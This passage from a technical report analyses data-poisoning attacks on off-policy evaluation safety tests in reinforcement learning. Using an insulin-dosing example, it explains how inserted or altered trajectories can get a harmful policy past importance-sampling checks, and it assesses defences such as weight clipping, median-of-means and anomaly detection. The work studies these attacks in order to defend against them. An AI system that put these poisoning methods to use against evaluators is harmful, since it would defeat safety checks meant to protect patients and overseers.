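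The other five items mainly save the attacker some false records. If it knows that there are 1,500 genuine trajectories but not δ, the estimator or the value of πb, it can insert 61 copies of H*. That is enough for IS at both typical values of δ, and for WIS unless πb is worth more than about 0.94. If the evaluator uses WIS, 60 of those copies were unnecessary, and even three trajectories with the maximum weight would look suspicious to someone who checked. So knowing more mostly helps the attacker to stay hidden. (Against a t-test or a Bernstein bound, the type of bound also affects which trajectory is best.)

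### DOPE needs the evaluator's own method

Lobo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the logged dataset, πe, the discount factor, and how the evaluator fits πb and the value function. The attacker doesn't need δ or the value of πb, because it targets the estimate rather than the verdict.

The attacker needs all this because an influence score is the slope of one estimate at one fitted model. If the evaluator uses different features, or penalises large parameters more heavily, the slopes change. Since attacks that only made the model fit badly did little damage, the formula for the value estimate is probably the most useful thing to know. But in every experiment the attacker knew which estimator the evaluator used, so the results don't show what happens if the attacker computes slopes for WIS and the evaluator uses a direct method.

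Lobo and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to healthcare, where developers typically benchmark their models and often publish them so that others can vet them before deployment. This is a good reason to assume that the attacker knows πe, but a weaker reason to assume the rest. Developers can publish a treatment policy without publishing the patients' records, and reading a public dataset doesn't let anyone change the evaluator's copy. Developers have also usually finished their own evaluation before they publish.

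The argument is strongest when a second hospital uses published code to check a published policy on its own records. An employee who enters records there could know the policy, the method and the data. But an attack on one hospital's records doesn't change those at other hospitals, so publication also makes a false result easier to discover.

### When the evaluator has to estimate πb

An evaluator who doesn't know πb has to estimate it from the logged dataset, but estimating it can also help when πb is known. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that importance sampling is often more accurate with probabilities estimated from the same data than with the true ones. Suppose πb gives a large dose 40% of the time, but by chance the patients in the dataset received one 43% of the time. Dividing by 0.43 instead of 0.40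 corrects for the excess.

The same correction also lowers the weight of an inserted H*, because the evaluator counts the false doses as part of what πb did. It lowers the weight more when the repeated state is rare. In the earlier counting example, the genuine records contained 10,000 steps with high blood sugar, 4,000 of them with a large dose. One copy of H* adds ten large doses, which lowers its weight only from 1,024 to about 1,009. If H* instead repeats a state that appears only ten times in the genuine records, four times with a large dose, then 14 of the 20 doses are large after the insertion, and the evaluator estimates a probability of 0.7. The weight of H* is then only 3.8, and the bad policy fails the WIS test.

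An attacker who expects this can insert two more trajectories, each with ten small doses in the same rare state. Then 14 of 40 doses are large, the estimated probability is 0.35 and the weight of H* is about 3,900. The two extra trajectories have almost no weight, so three false trajectories are enough for the policy to pass. But the attacker needs to know the counts in the dataset to plan them, which it didn't need when the evaluator knew πb.

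*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that small errors in the estimate of πb can bias importance sampling by an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An evaluator could keep the attacker from influencing this estimate by fitting it to a separate, trusted set of records. However, Hanna and colleagues found that using separate data often gives larger errors than using the same data to estimate πb and evaluate the policy.

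### What attackers with less knowledge have done to learners

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume nearly the opposite of what Lobo and colleagues do. Their attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm because, they argue, developers have no interest in revealing it. But the attacker needs the full dataset and can change only rewards.

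In the "policy contrast attack", the attacker first trains a bad policy on a copy of the data with the sign of every reward flipped. It also trains five good policies. It then raises the recorded rewards for actions close to the bad policy's choices and lowers them for actions close to the good policies' choices. The total change can be as large as flipping the sign of 30% of the rewards.

Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to know the victim's learning algorithm. They used six datasets from simulated robots and always gave the attacker and the victim different algorithms. The learned policies' scores added up to 488 with clean data and 331 after the attack. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random lowered the total to 414, but most of that loss came from a single dataset, on which random flipping did slightly more damage than the attack. So the attack can work without knowledge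 of the victim's algorithm, but its advantage over random changes varies between datasets.

The coverage attack by Zhou and colleagues, which erases rare patterns of behaviour, doesn't depend on the victim's algorithm either. To achieve their headline result, a 90% loss of performance from altering 1% of the data, the attacker must train its own agent on the clean dataset and use that agent's internal features to find the rare patterns. With the raw data alone, the average loss was 83%. In one task with a walking robot, an attacker with access to only 1% of the dataset still caused a 70% loss, compared with 86% with full access. It is unclear how many records the more limited attacker changed, because some of the results have an attacker with access to 1% of the data altering 5%, which can't be 5% of the whole dataset if the attacker can only change what it has access to.

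Both studies measure how well learned policies perform, not errors in value estimates. A dataset that leads to a bad learned policy may still give an accurate value estimate for a fixed πe.

The policy contrast attack would probably transfer between estimators if the attacker knew πe. Xu and colleagues point out that the altered dataset is equivalent to data from an environment with different rewards. Any accurate estimator would give the value of πe in that environment, so the attacker wouldn't need to know which estimator the evaluator uses. In the worked example, suppose that patients under πe have high blood sugar at two-thirds of their meals, and that the attacker adds 0.025 to the reward after every large dose at high blood sugar. Without discounting, the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.53, just enough to pass the WIS test. But the attacker has to alter 4,000 of the 15,000 recorded steps.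 The attack also fails if the evaluator calculates the value of πb from the same altered rewards, because that value rises too, from 0.5 to 0.57.

The theory behind the coverage attack is closer to policy evaluation than the experiments are. Zhou and colleagues measure poor coverage by the largest ratio between how often a policy produces a sequence of steps and how often the data contain it. For a complete trajectory, this ratio is the importance weight. They derive an upper limit on the error of a fitted value function, and the limit grows with the ratio. But a higher limit doesn't mean that the actual error grows or that it favours πe. To make a bad policy pass evaluation, the attacker would have to erase sequences that πe prefers and that ended badly, like those of the four deleted patients in the earlier example. The attacker can't find these sequences without knowing πe.

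An attack on a simpler kind of learner would transfer more easily. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose one of several options and learn from the rewards. The algorithms start from a log of past choices, to which the attacker adds false records. The attacker sees the genuine log and knows the algorithm, the range of rewards and the number of rounds to come. In a simulation with film ratings, the attack made the algorithm recommend the same film in every round after deployment, although only 11 of 669 viewers had rated it highly. When the true average reward of the promoted option is close to the minimum, the smallest successful attack uses about two-thirds of its false records to give that option high rewards and the rest to give its rivals low ones.

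The praise works by inflating the film's average reward in the log, which is also a value estimate for the policy that always recommends the film. An attack on an evaluation would probably need fewer false records, because no genuine ratings would arrive later to dilute them.

### Does it help to hide πe?

Keeping πe secret may do very little to protect WIS, even if H* depends on the ratio πe/πb. An attacker who knows neither policy can be sure to include H* by inserting one trajectory for every state-action pair, each repeating its pair throughout the episode and ending with a return of 1.

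Suppose the records in the worked example show only whether blood sugar was high or normal and whether the dose was large or small. The attacker then needs four trajectories, one for each combination. Wrong guesses don't hurt the attack, because adding a return of 1 never lowers the WIS estimate. The lower bound rises from 0.37 to at least 0.61, and the bad policy passes.

Secrecy protects IS much more than WIS. On Ozisik and Thomas's 3 × 3 grid, the agent can move in four directions from each of eight squares, so there are 32 combinations of square and move. To be sure of passing the IS test, the attacker would need to add 78 copies of a false trajectory for each combination, or about 2,500 in total, to a dataset of 1,500 genuine ones. WIS is also safer when the states are detailed measurements, because there are too many combinations to list. But an attacker could still guess that a new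 insulin policy differs from the old one mainly in how it treats high blood sugar.

A policy that is already running is hard to keep secret. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the attacker reconstructs a hidden policy by observing situations and the choices the policy makes in them. This is mostly a risk for the behavior policy πb, since a new evaluation policy πe that has never run has made no choices to observe.

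The evaluator could also choose πe only after the data are fixed. Thomas and colleagues already come close to this by separating choosing from testing. To use the exact H*, an attacker must then either change the test data between the choice and the test or predict the choice. If one program runs both steps on a sealed copy of the data, the attacker cannot change the data in between. An attacker who has the data and the search algorithm can still predict the choice by running the search.

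Adding randomness after the data are sealed makes the evaluation harder for an attacker to predict. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) study an evaluation in which a bandit algorithm reads logged records in order. Their attacker can read the records but changes only the model that scores them, and tailors the change to that order. Randomly shuffling part of the log before the evaluation made the attack much less successful. Shuffling does not protect IS or WIS, which give the same result in any order, but randomly splitting the records into choice and test sets would at least stop the attacker from deciding which set each false record goes into.

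Ozisik and Thomas's defence, clipping, doesn't rely on secrecy. According to their paper, the best attack stays the same even if the attacker knows about the clipping. However, an attacker who knows the cap can pick a less conspicuous trajectory, because with clipping, any trajectory whose weight reaches the cap does as much damage as H*.

### Attacks on the choice of πe

Choosing πe late can also let the attacker influence the choice. Suppose the attacker inserts ten trajectories before the split, each showing ten large doses at high blood sugar and a return of 1. If the split is random, there is an 89% chance that at least one lands in the fifth used for choosing and at least one in the part used for testing. A single copy among the 375 genuine trajectories in that fifth raises the WIS estimate for the bad policy from 0.4 to 0.84. A search for the policy with the highest estimate will therefore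 tend to pick this one, or one that gives large doses even more often, and the copies in the other part then help it pass the test. The attacker doesn't have to discover πe, because the false records steer the search toward a policy whose estimate they raise.

Ozisik and Thomas are right that such attacks leave the definition of α-security unchanged, but the attacks can change the level of security a defender has. For IS, α′ is proportional to i*, which depends on πe. If the attacker steers the search from a candidate whose largest per-step ratio is 1.5 to one whose largest is 2, i* rises from 58 to 1,024, and α′ for one insertion rises from 0.04 to 0.69. A defender who had calculated α′ for the first candidate would be relying on the wrong figure. Restricting the search in advance to policies close to πb would limit this effect, but it would also rule out improvements that require a larger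 change.

The reviewer who raised the choice of πe also asked about algorithms designed to guarantee a safe improvement without a separate safety test, and guessed that they would not be robust at all. Ozisik and Thomas reply in the paper that such methods need different assumptions and another model of the attacker. Without a separate test, the attacker only needs to attack the choice of policy.

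## Can the defender limit the damage without knowing which trajectories are false?

A defender can limit the damage without knowing which records are false by capping how much any single record contributes to the estimate. Ozisik and Thomas's defence, Panacea, does this. With IS it works as they promise, but with a drawback that depends on how much the two policies differ. With WIS, their formula usually sets the cap so low that the test no longer evaluates πe.

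### Capping every weight

The user gives Panacea two numbers: α, the largest artificial rise in the lower bound that the user will accept, and an upper limit on k. Panacea uses these to compute the cap c for clipping the importance weights, then runs the usual safety test.

Panacea limits the damage without identifying the false trajectories. Returns are at most 1 and weights at most c, so k false trajectories can add at most k·c to the sum of weighted returns, whichever ones they are. The guarantee depends on the user's limit on k being correct.

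For IS, the cap follows from the largest possible increase in the bound. Without clipping, that increase is i* · [S + k/(n + k)], where S is again the amount by which the extra records shrink the square root in the margin. After clipping, no weight exceeds c, so c replaces i* in both the attacker's contribution and the margin. Setting the result equal to α and solving gives

c = α / [S + k/(n + k)]

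S is small, so c is roughly α·n/k. In the worked example, with n = 1,500, k = 10 and α = 0.1, the bracket is 0.0067 and c is 14.9. A copy of H* then counts as 14.9 instead of 1,024. The formula doesn't contain the policies or the episode length, so an attacker no longer benefits from long episodes.

Clipping also keeps the IS test valid on clean data because, like the capping by Thomas and colleagues, it can only lower the estimate. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies the same argument to a different kind of certificate, which stays valid under clipping but becomes more conservative.

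### An attacker who knows the cap

One reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked what happens if the attacker knows that the defender uses Panacea. H* remains a best choice for the attacker, because raising a false trajectory's weight or return still never reduces the lower bound.

But with the cap, any trajectory that reaches it and has a return of 1 serves the attacker as well as H* does. If the cap is 14.9 and a patient has high blood sugar at all ten meals, eight large doses are enough, since they give a weight of 28. If blood sugar were always high, πb would produce eight or more large doses in an average of about 18 of 1,500 episodes, but all ten in only 0.16. Ten extra records with eight large doses each would therefore be much harder to notice than ten copies of H*, although their perfect returns could still reveal them.

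### What the cap did in the IS experiments

Ozisik and Thomas repeated their insertion experiments with Panacea, using up to 150 false trajectories. They gave it the exact number of false trajectories each time, so the cap fell as that number rose. The table shows how many copies of H* were needed for the bad policy to pass with IS. The calculated rows use the formula for the attacked bound with δ = 0.05 and assume that clipping leaves the genuine records unchanged.

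| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, reported | never | 59 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Diabetes, calculated | never | 58 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Grid, reported | never | 68 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Grid, calculated | never | 61 | 54 | 50 | 49 |

These numbers are all close to 49 because c, like i* in the undefended test, multiplies both the attacker's contribution and the margin. From 49 copies on, the attacker has a surplus of

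c · [ k/(n + k) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) ]

which has to cover the difference in value between the two policies, about 0.07 in both environments. With α = 5 the cap is about 156 and the surplus is 0.08, which is only just enough in the diabetes simulator and not quite enough on the grid. Lower caps make the surplus grow more slowly. With α = 0.1 it never covers the difference, and the same calculation shows that going beyond 150 copies would not have helped the attacker.

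The largest mismatch, 68 against 61 on the grid, probably arises because clipping also affects genuine records. The cap of about 11 would explain the reported number if it lowered the clean estimate for πe from 0.728 to about 0.69.

The guarantee applies only if the user raises the threshold to the value of πb plus α. Ozisik and Thomas compared the bound with the value of πb alone, so the failure at 59 copies with α = 0.5 doesn't contradict the guarantee. On the grid, πb has a value of 0.797, so adding 0.5 would put the threshold above 1, the highest value any policy can have. A useful α there has to be well below 0.2. Ozisik and Thomas advise choosing α based on how much good and bad policies differ in the application, but admit this may be difficult.

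### What the cap costs an honest user

Another reviewer doubted whether Panacea would be useful in practice, given how the cap depends on α and k. The experiments can't settle this because πe was worse than πb in both environments, so a defence that rejected every policy would have had a perfect score.

The worked example gives some idea of how much clipping weakens the lower bound. The table assumes α = 0.1 and the extreme case in which blood sugar is high at all ten meals. The average importance weight under πb is 1 before clipping, so the average after clipping shows how much of the evidence about πe is left. The last column gives the lower bound we could expect for a perfect policy, one that treats patients as πe does and gives each of them a return of 1.

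| False trajectories allowed for, k | Cap, c | Margin | Average weight after clipping | Lower bound for a perfect policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 4.670 | 0.872 | −3.798 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 0.470 | 0.505 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.192 |
| 150 | 1.1 | 0.034 | 0.180 | 0.146 |

Even the perfect policy's lower bound stays far below πb's 0.5 at every cap, because a high cap makes the margin too wide and a low cap removes too much of the weight.

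Panacea does not cause all of this, since the undefended IS test already rejects everything and withstands ten insertions. At k = 10, the cap changes only the margin, which shrinks from 32 to 0.47. A moderate cap can make IS more usable even without an attack. With a cap of 170, the average clipped weight is 0.91, and if returns are unrelated to weights, a policy worth 0.6 would pass with about 21 million trajectories, compared with 157 million without a cap.

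The loss is also much smaller when the policies are similar. If no genuine weight is above 3, the cap for k = 50 removes nothing, and the only loss is the margin of 0.096. In the diabetes simulator, where πb is worth 0.218, a policy with a clipped estimate of about 0.31 would then pass the ordinary test, and one with 0.41 would pass at the raised threshold. That is a large but not unreasonable improvement to require.

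Two recent studies of clean data found that the effect of a cap depends on the weights it is applied to. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on advertising systems, compares caps of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 in a simulation. A cap of 1 removes all the extra weight that importance sampling gives to underrepresented records. The errors with caps of 10, 20 and 100 differed by at most about half a percentage point. When the effective sample size was 20–40% of the nominal one, any of these three caps reduced the error by 4 to 8 points compared with using no weights. A cap of 15 might therefore reduce accuracy very little in a similar problem, where the weights aren't products of ten ratios.

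*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examines weights that are already bounded, for example at 5. Many records had moderately inflated weights, which made the estimates unreliable, and clipping the largest weights didn't help. The paper recommends clipping where weights are unbounded, but not as a substitute for good coverage. Similarly, a defender can cap weights to stop a false record from dominating the estimate, but the cap doesn't make up for missing evidence about what happens to patients under πe.

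### With WIS, the cap removes πe from the calculation

For WIS, Ozisik and Thomas start from their upper limit on the increase, S + k·i*/(i_min + k·i*), where i_min is the smallest weight that any trajectory can have. Replacing i* by c and solving for c gives

c = i_min · (α − S) / [ k · (1 − α + S) ]

The cap is therefore proportional to the *smallest* possible weight, i_min. In the worked example, i_min is about 1/59,000, the weight of ten small doses at high blood sugar. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, the cap is about 1 in 5 million.

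Every weight in the dataset is above this cap, including the smallest, so Panacea sets them all to the same number. That number then cancels:

(c·g₁ + … + c·gₙ) / (c + … + c) = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

The result is the plain average of the logged returns, which estimates the value of πb and no longer depends on the probabilities under πe. This happens whenever α − S is below k/(k + 1), so it happens for every k if α is 0.5 or less.

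It explains the WIS results well. In the diabetes simulator, Ozisik and Thomas report that the test fails at 65 false trajectories for both α = 0.01 and α = 0.5. Changing α made no difference because the estimate was the same plain average both times. With the reported value of 0.218 for πb, the plain average should fail at 62. It would fail at 65 if the logged returns averaged 0.0013 less. An error of this size is plausible for a value estimated from 10,000 runs.

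The test never failed on the grid, but the experiment stopped at 150 copies and the attacker would need about 253. The attacker would need that many because the logged returns there average 0.797, so a false return of 1 raises the average by much less.

The remaining diabetes result is a failure at one copy with α = 1, where the cap is very high. The formula's denominator is almost zero at that α, which makes the cap for k = 1 about 95,000 times i_min. That is probably above every weight in the diabetes problem, so Panacea clips nothing and a single H* still gets through. On the grid, long episodes can make i_min so small that even this cap is below nearly every genuine weight. The estimate would then still be the plain average, which fits the report that WIS with Panacea never failed on the grid at any α.

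A better policy could pass only by luck, because the lower bound is the same for every πe, however good or bad the policy is. The bound is the average logged return minus 0.03, so it is usually 0.03 below the value of πb. Ozisik and Thomas write that a lower cap makes the algorithm more likely to keep πb, but they don't mention that with WIS it almost always does. In the diabetes simulator, clipping raised the bad policy's estimate from about 0.145 to about 0.218, and only the margin kept the policy from passing.

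The collapse also breaks the guarantee for small values of α. Once all the weights are equal, lowering the cap further has no effect, and the k false trajectories keep k/(n + k) of the total weight. With 65 of them in the diabetes simulator, the bound rises by about 0.033, more than three times the guaranteed 0.01. With roughly 85, the bad policy would pass even at the raised threshold. The proof mistakenly keeps the smallest genuine weight at i_min even when a lower cap would reduce it.

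### A higher cap for WIS

The formula gives such a low cap because it allows for a dataset in which the genuine trajectories have almost no weight. The defender can rule this out by checking the total weight. After clipping, k false trajectories have a combined weight of at most k·c, so the genuine ones have at least the total minus k·c.

In the worked example with high blood sugar at every meal and a cap of 5, the 1,500 genuine weights sum to about 575 after clipping. Ten copies of H* add 50, or 8% of the new total. If the clipped estimate for the bad policy is still 0.4, the copies raise it to 0.45, and the policy fails. A good policy with a clipped estimate of 0.6 passes on clean data, so a cap can protect WIS without making it useless.

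This argument depends on the clipped estimate still being 0.4. Clipping can only lower an IS estimate, but it can move a WIS estimate in either direction. The four patients who did badly on the doses that πe prefers each have a weight of 100 and a return of 0. If no other weight exceeds 5, capping weights at 5 reduces these patients' combined weight from 400 to 20. The estimate for the bad policy then rises from 0.4 to 600/1,120, or 0.54, and the lower bound becomes 0.504, so the policy passes even without an attacker.

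Quasi-α-security doesn't account for this problem. For Panacea, Ozisik and Thomas compare the attacked bound with the *clipped* bound on clean data, so the guarantee doesn't cover damage from the clipping itself. With IS, clipping does no such damage, because the clipped test errs toward rejection.

### Smoother limits on the weights

A cap treats a weight of 15 and a weight of 1,024 alike and leaves everything below 15 alone. Statisticians have proposed many gentler ways to shrink large weights, mostly to reduce variance. The recent log-sum-exponential estimator goes further and limits each record's whole weighted return. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, developed it for problems with a single decision, but the formula needs only the weighted returns zᵢ = wᵢgᵢ:

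estimate = (1/λ) · ln[ (e^(λz₁) + … + e^(λzₙ)) / n ], with λ below 0

Each record enters through e^(λz), which is 1 for a weighted return of 0 and approaches 0 for a very large one. A false trajectory with an enormous weight adds practically nothing to the sum. It still counts as a record, so the average inside the logarithm falls, and the estimate rises because λ is negative. At worst, k inserted records multiply that average by n/(n + k), which raises the estimate by

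ln(1 + k/n) / |λ|

The limit (a calculation for this setting, not a theorem in the paper) doesn't depend on i*, so the attacker gains nothing more once its weights are large. With n = 1,500 and k = 10, the logarithm is 0.0066. Setting λ to −1/15 therefore limits the increase to 0.1, almost exactly as a cap of 15 does for IS, so 1/|λ| is in effect the cap.

The estimator has a similar drawback. It understates the average, and the gap grows as λ moves further from 0. In a test by Behnamnia and colleagues with a true average of 1 and occasional very large values, the estimate was about 0.16 too low with λ = −0.1, and collecting more data didn't reduce this. But it varied so little that with 1,000 records its mean squared error was 0.06, compared with 1.02 for the ordinary average.

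Moving λ toward 0 as the dataset grows removes the bias in the long run. If |λ| is 1/√n, the damage from k false records is at most about k/√n. This limit shrinks as n grows if the number of false records is fixed, but it grows with √n if they make up a fixed share of the dataset.

In their evaluation experiment, Behnamnia and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each from a simulated problem with unbounded rewards. The log-sum-exponential estimator had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.052 for capped importance sampling and 0.059 for the weighted version. When rewards had a heavier tail, the errors were 0.67, 134 and 134, respectively. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage for this topic, because capping the weights doesn't limit unbounded rewards, a weakness that doesn't matter when returns lie between 0 and 1.

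More importantly, nobody in these experiments chose records to mislead the estimator. Behnamnia and colleagues prove a result about corrupted rewards, but it concerns the quality of a learned policy when the reward distribution shifts. An attacker who inserts H* chooses the weight as well as the reward.

Behnamnia and colleagues also list the formulas for several other methods. The next table shows five limits applied to a trajectory with a return of 1, using settings chosen for this report to make the limits roughly comparable.

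| Limit on a weight w | w = 15 becomes | w = 1,024 becomes | Largest possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap: the smaller of w and 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Power mean: 15w / (14 + w) | 7.8 | 14.8 | just under 15 |
| Logarithmic smoothing: 15 · ln(1 + w/15) | 10.4 | 63.6 | no limit |
| Exponential smoothing: √w | 3.9 | 32 | no limit |
| Optimistic shrinkage: 900w / (w² + 900) | 12 | 0.9 | 15, at w = 30 |

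Logarithmic and exponential smoothing weaken H*, but they have no upper bound, so the attacker can compensate with longer episodes. The power mean has an upper bound and behaves much like a cap.

Optimistic shrinkage differs from the other limits because it nearly ignores the largest weights. H* is therefore a poor attack against it, and an attacker does the most damage by inserting trajectories with a weight of about 30. In the worked example, a trajectory with eight large doses and two small ones has a weight very close to that. πb occasionally produces such trajectories, so a defender may find the false ones harder to notice under this limit than under a cap.

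It is not yet known how these methods would compare under a deliberate attack on an evaluation. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds that its own smooth correction leads to better policies than the power mean or optimistic shrinkage, especially when the policy that produced the data was poor. But it compared the methods for learning policies rather than evaluating them, and it used unpoisoned data.

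### Finding the false records instead

Limiting weights reduces the influence of genuine records as well as false ones. A defender who could tell them apart could remove the false ones and leave the rest unchanged.

One way is to start from a small sample of trajectories that someone has checked. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) train a classifier to distinguish trajectories in the checked sample from those in the main dataset. If the classifier gives a trajectory probability d of belonging to the checked sample, the trajectory gets a trust weight of d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2. A learner then imitates the trajectories in proportion to their weights. The method needs no information about how the data were corrupted.

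They tested it on simulated robots, with a vetted sample of 20% of the expert trajectories, and corrupted the rewards, states, actions or transitions in 20% to 100% of the main data. The learned policies kept over 80% of their clean performance when up to 60% of the trajectories were corrupted, while ordinary imitation lost performance steadily. On one robot, the method still did very well when every trajectory had corrupted actions, which is hard to explain by its own logic because there were no clean trajectories left to favour.

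If the trust weight were used in evaluation, it would multiply the importance weight. A confident classifier could then reduce the weight of a copy of H* from 1,024 to about 1, making the copy harmless. But if the classifier were unsure, with d at 0.5, the weight would stay at 1,024.

The classifier would also have trouble with the genuine records that matter most. In the worked example, a vetted sample of 300 trajectories would contain three or four with eight or more large doses, even if blood sugar were always high, and almost certainly none with ten. The classifier has to learn from those few what a legitimate high-weight trajectory looks like. If it flags rare trajectories as corrupt, it will discard the evidence about πe and keep the evidence about πb, just as a low cap does.

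A simpler option is to evaluate πe on the 300 vetted trajectories alone. The WIS formula from the worked example gives them a margin of 0.07, so a good policy with an estimate of 0.6 would pass without any of the suspect data. The formula understates the margin when a few records hold most of the weight, so the suspect data might still be useful. But a defender who can check a fifth of the records should first consider what the unchecked records would add.

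Without a vetted sample, the defender has to find the false records using only the dataset itself. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The method adds noise to the whole dataset until clean and corrupted records are hard to tell apart, and trains one model to predict the noise. It then applies that model to the original records and flags those in which the model detects a lot of noise. A second model, trained on the unflagged records, repairs the flagged ones.

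In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the data, either at random or with an optimised attack. Repairing the data raised the average score of learned policies in every comparison, by about 24% overall for the optimised attacks. When they removed the corrupted records instead, the learners didn't fully recover, particularly with small datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gaps that removal leaves in the sequences.

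Gaps would be even worse for importance sampling, which needs the ratio for every step. If each step had an independent 30% chance of being corrupted and the evaluator discarded every trajectory with a corrupted step, only about 42 of 1,500 ten-step trajectories would remain. Repairing the steps avoids that loss, but a repaired state or action changes the importance weight. Because the weight is the product of the ratios, an error in one ratio affects the whole weight.

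Inserted trajectories pose a different problem, because Liu and colleagues' detector looks for noise added to genuine records. H* has no such noise, since its state is the same at every step. Even if the detector flagged it, there would be no original record to restore. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) offers a more general framework for testing detectors. It fits them on clean trajectories, injects faults into stored ones, and gives the detectors only the resulting records, without access to a simulator. A defender with a vetted sample is in much the same position, though injected faults are easier to detect than an attack by someone who knows the detector.

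Pandian and Baheri measured how well a learned policy performed, as did Liu and colleagues, but a filter that helps a learner could still mislead an evaluator. A learner can usually do without a few unusual trajectories, but losing the four patients with high weights and zero returns would distort a WIS evaluation. An anomaly detector is likely to flag patients like these, who suddenly do badly on an unusual sequence of doses.

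## Must the defender know how many trajectories are false?

A defender can limit the influence of every trajectory without knowing which ones are false, but any guarantee still depends on an upper limit on how many are false. Statisticians have found ways to estimate an average accurately without that upper limit. However, a safety test needs a confidence lower bound, which is much harder to obtain when the number of false trajectories is unknown.

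Panacea uses the user's limit on k to set its cap. In the worked example, a limit of 10 and an accepted rise of 0.1 gave a cap of 14.9. With that cap, 30 false trajectories could raise the IS bound by about 0.30. The damage grows roughly in proportion to k, so a guess slightly too low does limited harm. If clipping left the genuine records unchanged, the attacker would need 61 copies of H* to get the bad policy past the ordinary threshold. A guess too high lowers the cap and removes more of the genuine evidence about πe.

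### The median of many averages

Median-of-means is an older statistical method that needs no cap. The analyst shuffles the trajectories, splits them into blocks, averages the weighted returns in each block, and takes the median of those averages.

Suppose the dataset holds 1,510 trajectories, ten of them false, and the analyst divides them into 41 blocks of 36 or 37. Each false trajectory is in only one block, so at least 31 blocks are clean. The median is the 21st lowest of the 41 block averages. If ten blocks are contaminated and their averages are all above the clean ones, the median is the 21st lowest of the 31 clean averages, and if they are all below, it is the 11th lowest. The median stays within the range of the clean averages whether a false trajectory has a weight of 1,024 or a billion.

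For example, if the genuine weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the block averages are roughly normal, ten copies of H* can move the median by only about 0.07, but they would raise the ordinary IS estimate by 6.8.

The protection ends abruptly once more than half the blocks contain a false trajectory. With 20 false trajectories, 21 blocks are still clean, and the median is at most the highest clean average. With 21 false trajectories in different blocks, the attacker can push the median as high as the weights allow. The analyst needs more than 2k blocks to protect against k false trajectories, so this method also requires a limit on k.

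Importance weights cause another problem because a few rare trajectories account for most of the total weight. For the perfect policy from the previous section, with blood sugar again high at all ten meals, trajectories with eight or more large doses make up 1.2% of the records but 68% of the expected weight. About 63% of the clean blocks contain none of these trajectories, so the median block average is about 0.45. The policy's true value is 1, but this estimate makes it look worse than πb. In the same case, Panacea's cap for ten false trajectories leaves an average weight of 0.505.

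The clean block averages also differ so much here that keeping the median within their range is weak protection. Ten false trajectories could raise the median from about 0.45 to about 0.89.

### Median-of-means in off-policy evaluation

*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) builds an off-policy evaluation method, ROAM, on this idea. ROAM splits the trajectories into blocks, fits a value function to each block and takes the median of the fitted values for every state and action. It then estimates πe's value by averaging those medians over starting states and πe's actions.

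ROAM is designed for rewards that are occasionally extreme by nature, as in financial markets, and not for an adversary. Its evaluation experiments used 100 episodes of the pole-balancing task Cartpole, with heavy-tailed random noise added to the rewards. The ROAM methods were 1.5 to 30 times more accurate than standard ones, by root mean squared error. Averaging the blocks' results instead of taking the median gave no such protection. A moderate number of blocks worked best, because very small blocks make each fit inaccurate.

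The noise in these experiments was symmetric around zero, so taking a median didn't systematically lower the estimate. Importance weights are skewed, so the good results may not carry over to importance sampling.

In the theorem behind ROAM, the number of blocks depends only on the allowed failure probability. A 5% probability gives 30 blocks, and most of them would contain no false trajectories as long as there were at most 14 in the dataset. But the theorem assumes that all the records are genuine, so this protection is a by-product.

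A weighted version of ROAM avoids the product of ten ratios by using a single ratio for each step, which is how often πe would reach that state and action divided by how often they occur in the data. If blood sugar is always high in the worked example, this ratio is at most 2, so a copy of H* would count for 2 instead of 1,024. But the evaluator has to estimate the ratio from the records. Zhu and colleagues show that errors in this estimate add to the error in the final value, and an attacker who inserts whole trajectories can cause such errors.

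They also suggest using a low quantile of the block estimates as a lower confidence bound. With 41 blocks, the third-lowest estimate would correspond roughly to the 5% level. An attacker would have to contaminate 39 blocks to control that estimate completely and pass a bad policy, but could block a good one by contaminating only three if one bad record can ruin a block's estimate, as it can with WIS. The bound is also very cautious, because each estimate uses only about 37 trajectories.

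### When an adversary corrupts the rewards

Temporal-difference learning estimates a policy's value without importance weights. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the current state a little toward the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) studied an adversary who can replace each reward, with probability ε, by any number. They proved that the adversary can make the ordinary algorithm converge to any value function it can represent, however small ε is.

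The simplest case has one state, a reward of 0.04 at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, so the true value is 0.04/0.1, or 0.4. If the adversary replaces one reward in a thousand with 20, the average reward rises to about 0.06 and the estimated value to 0.6. This attack needs a reward far outside the normal range. If the evaluator rejects rewards above 0.1, which would give a return of 1 if received at every step, replacing one reward in a thousand can raise the estimate only to 0.4006. A limit on returns protects importance sampling (IS) much less, because the importance weight can multiply a permitted return by 1,024.

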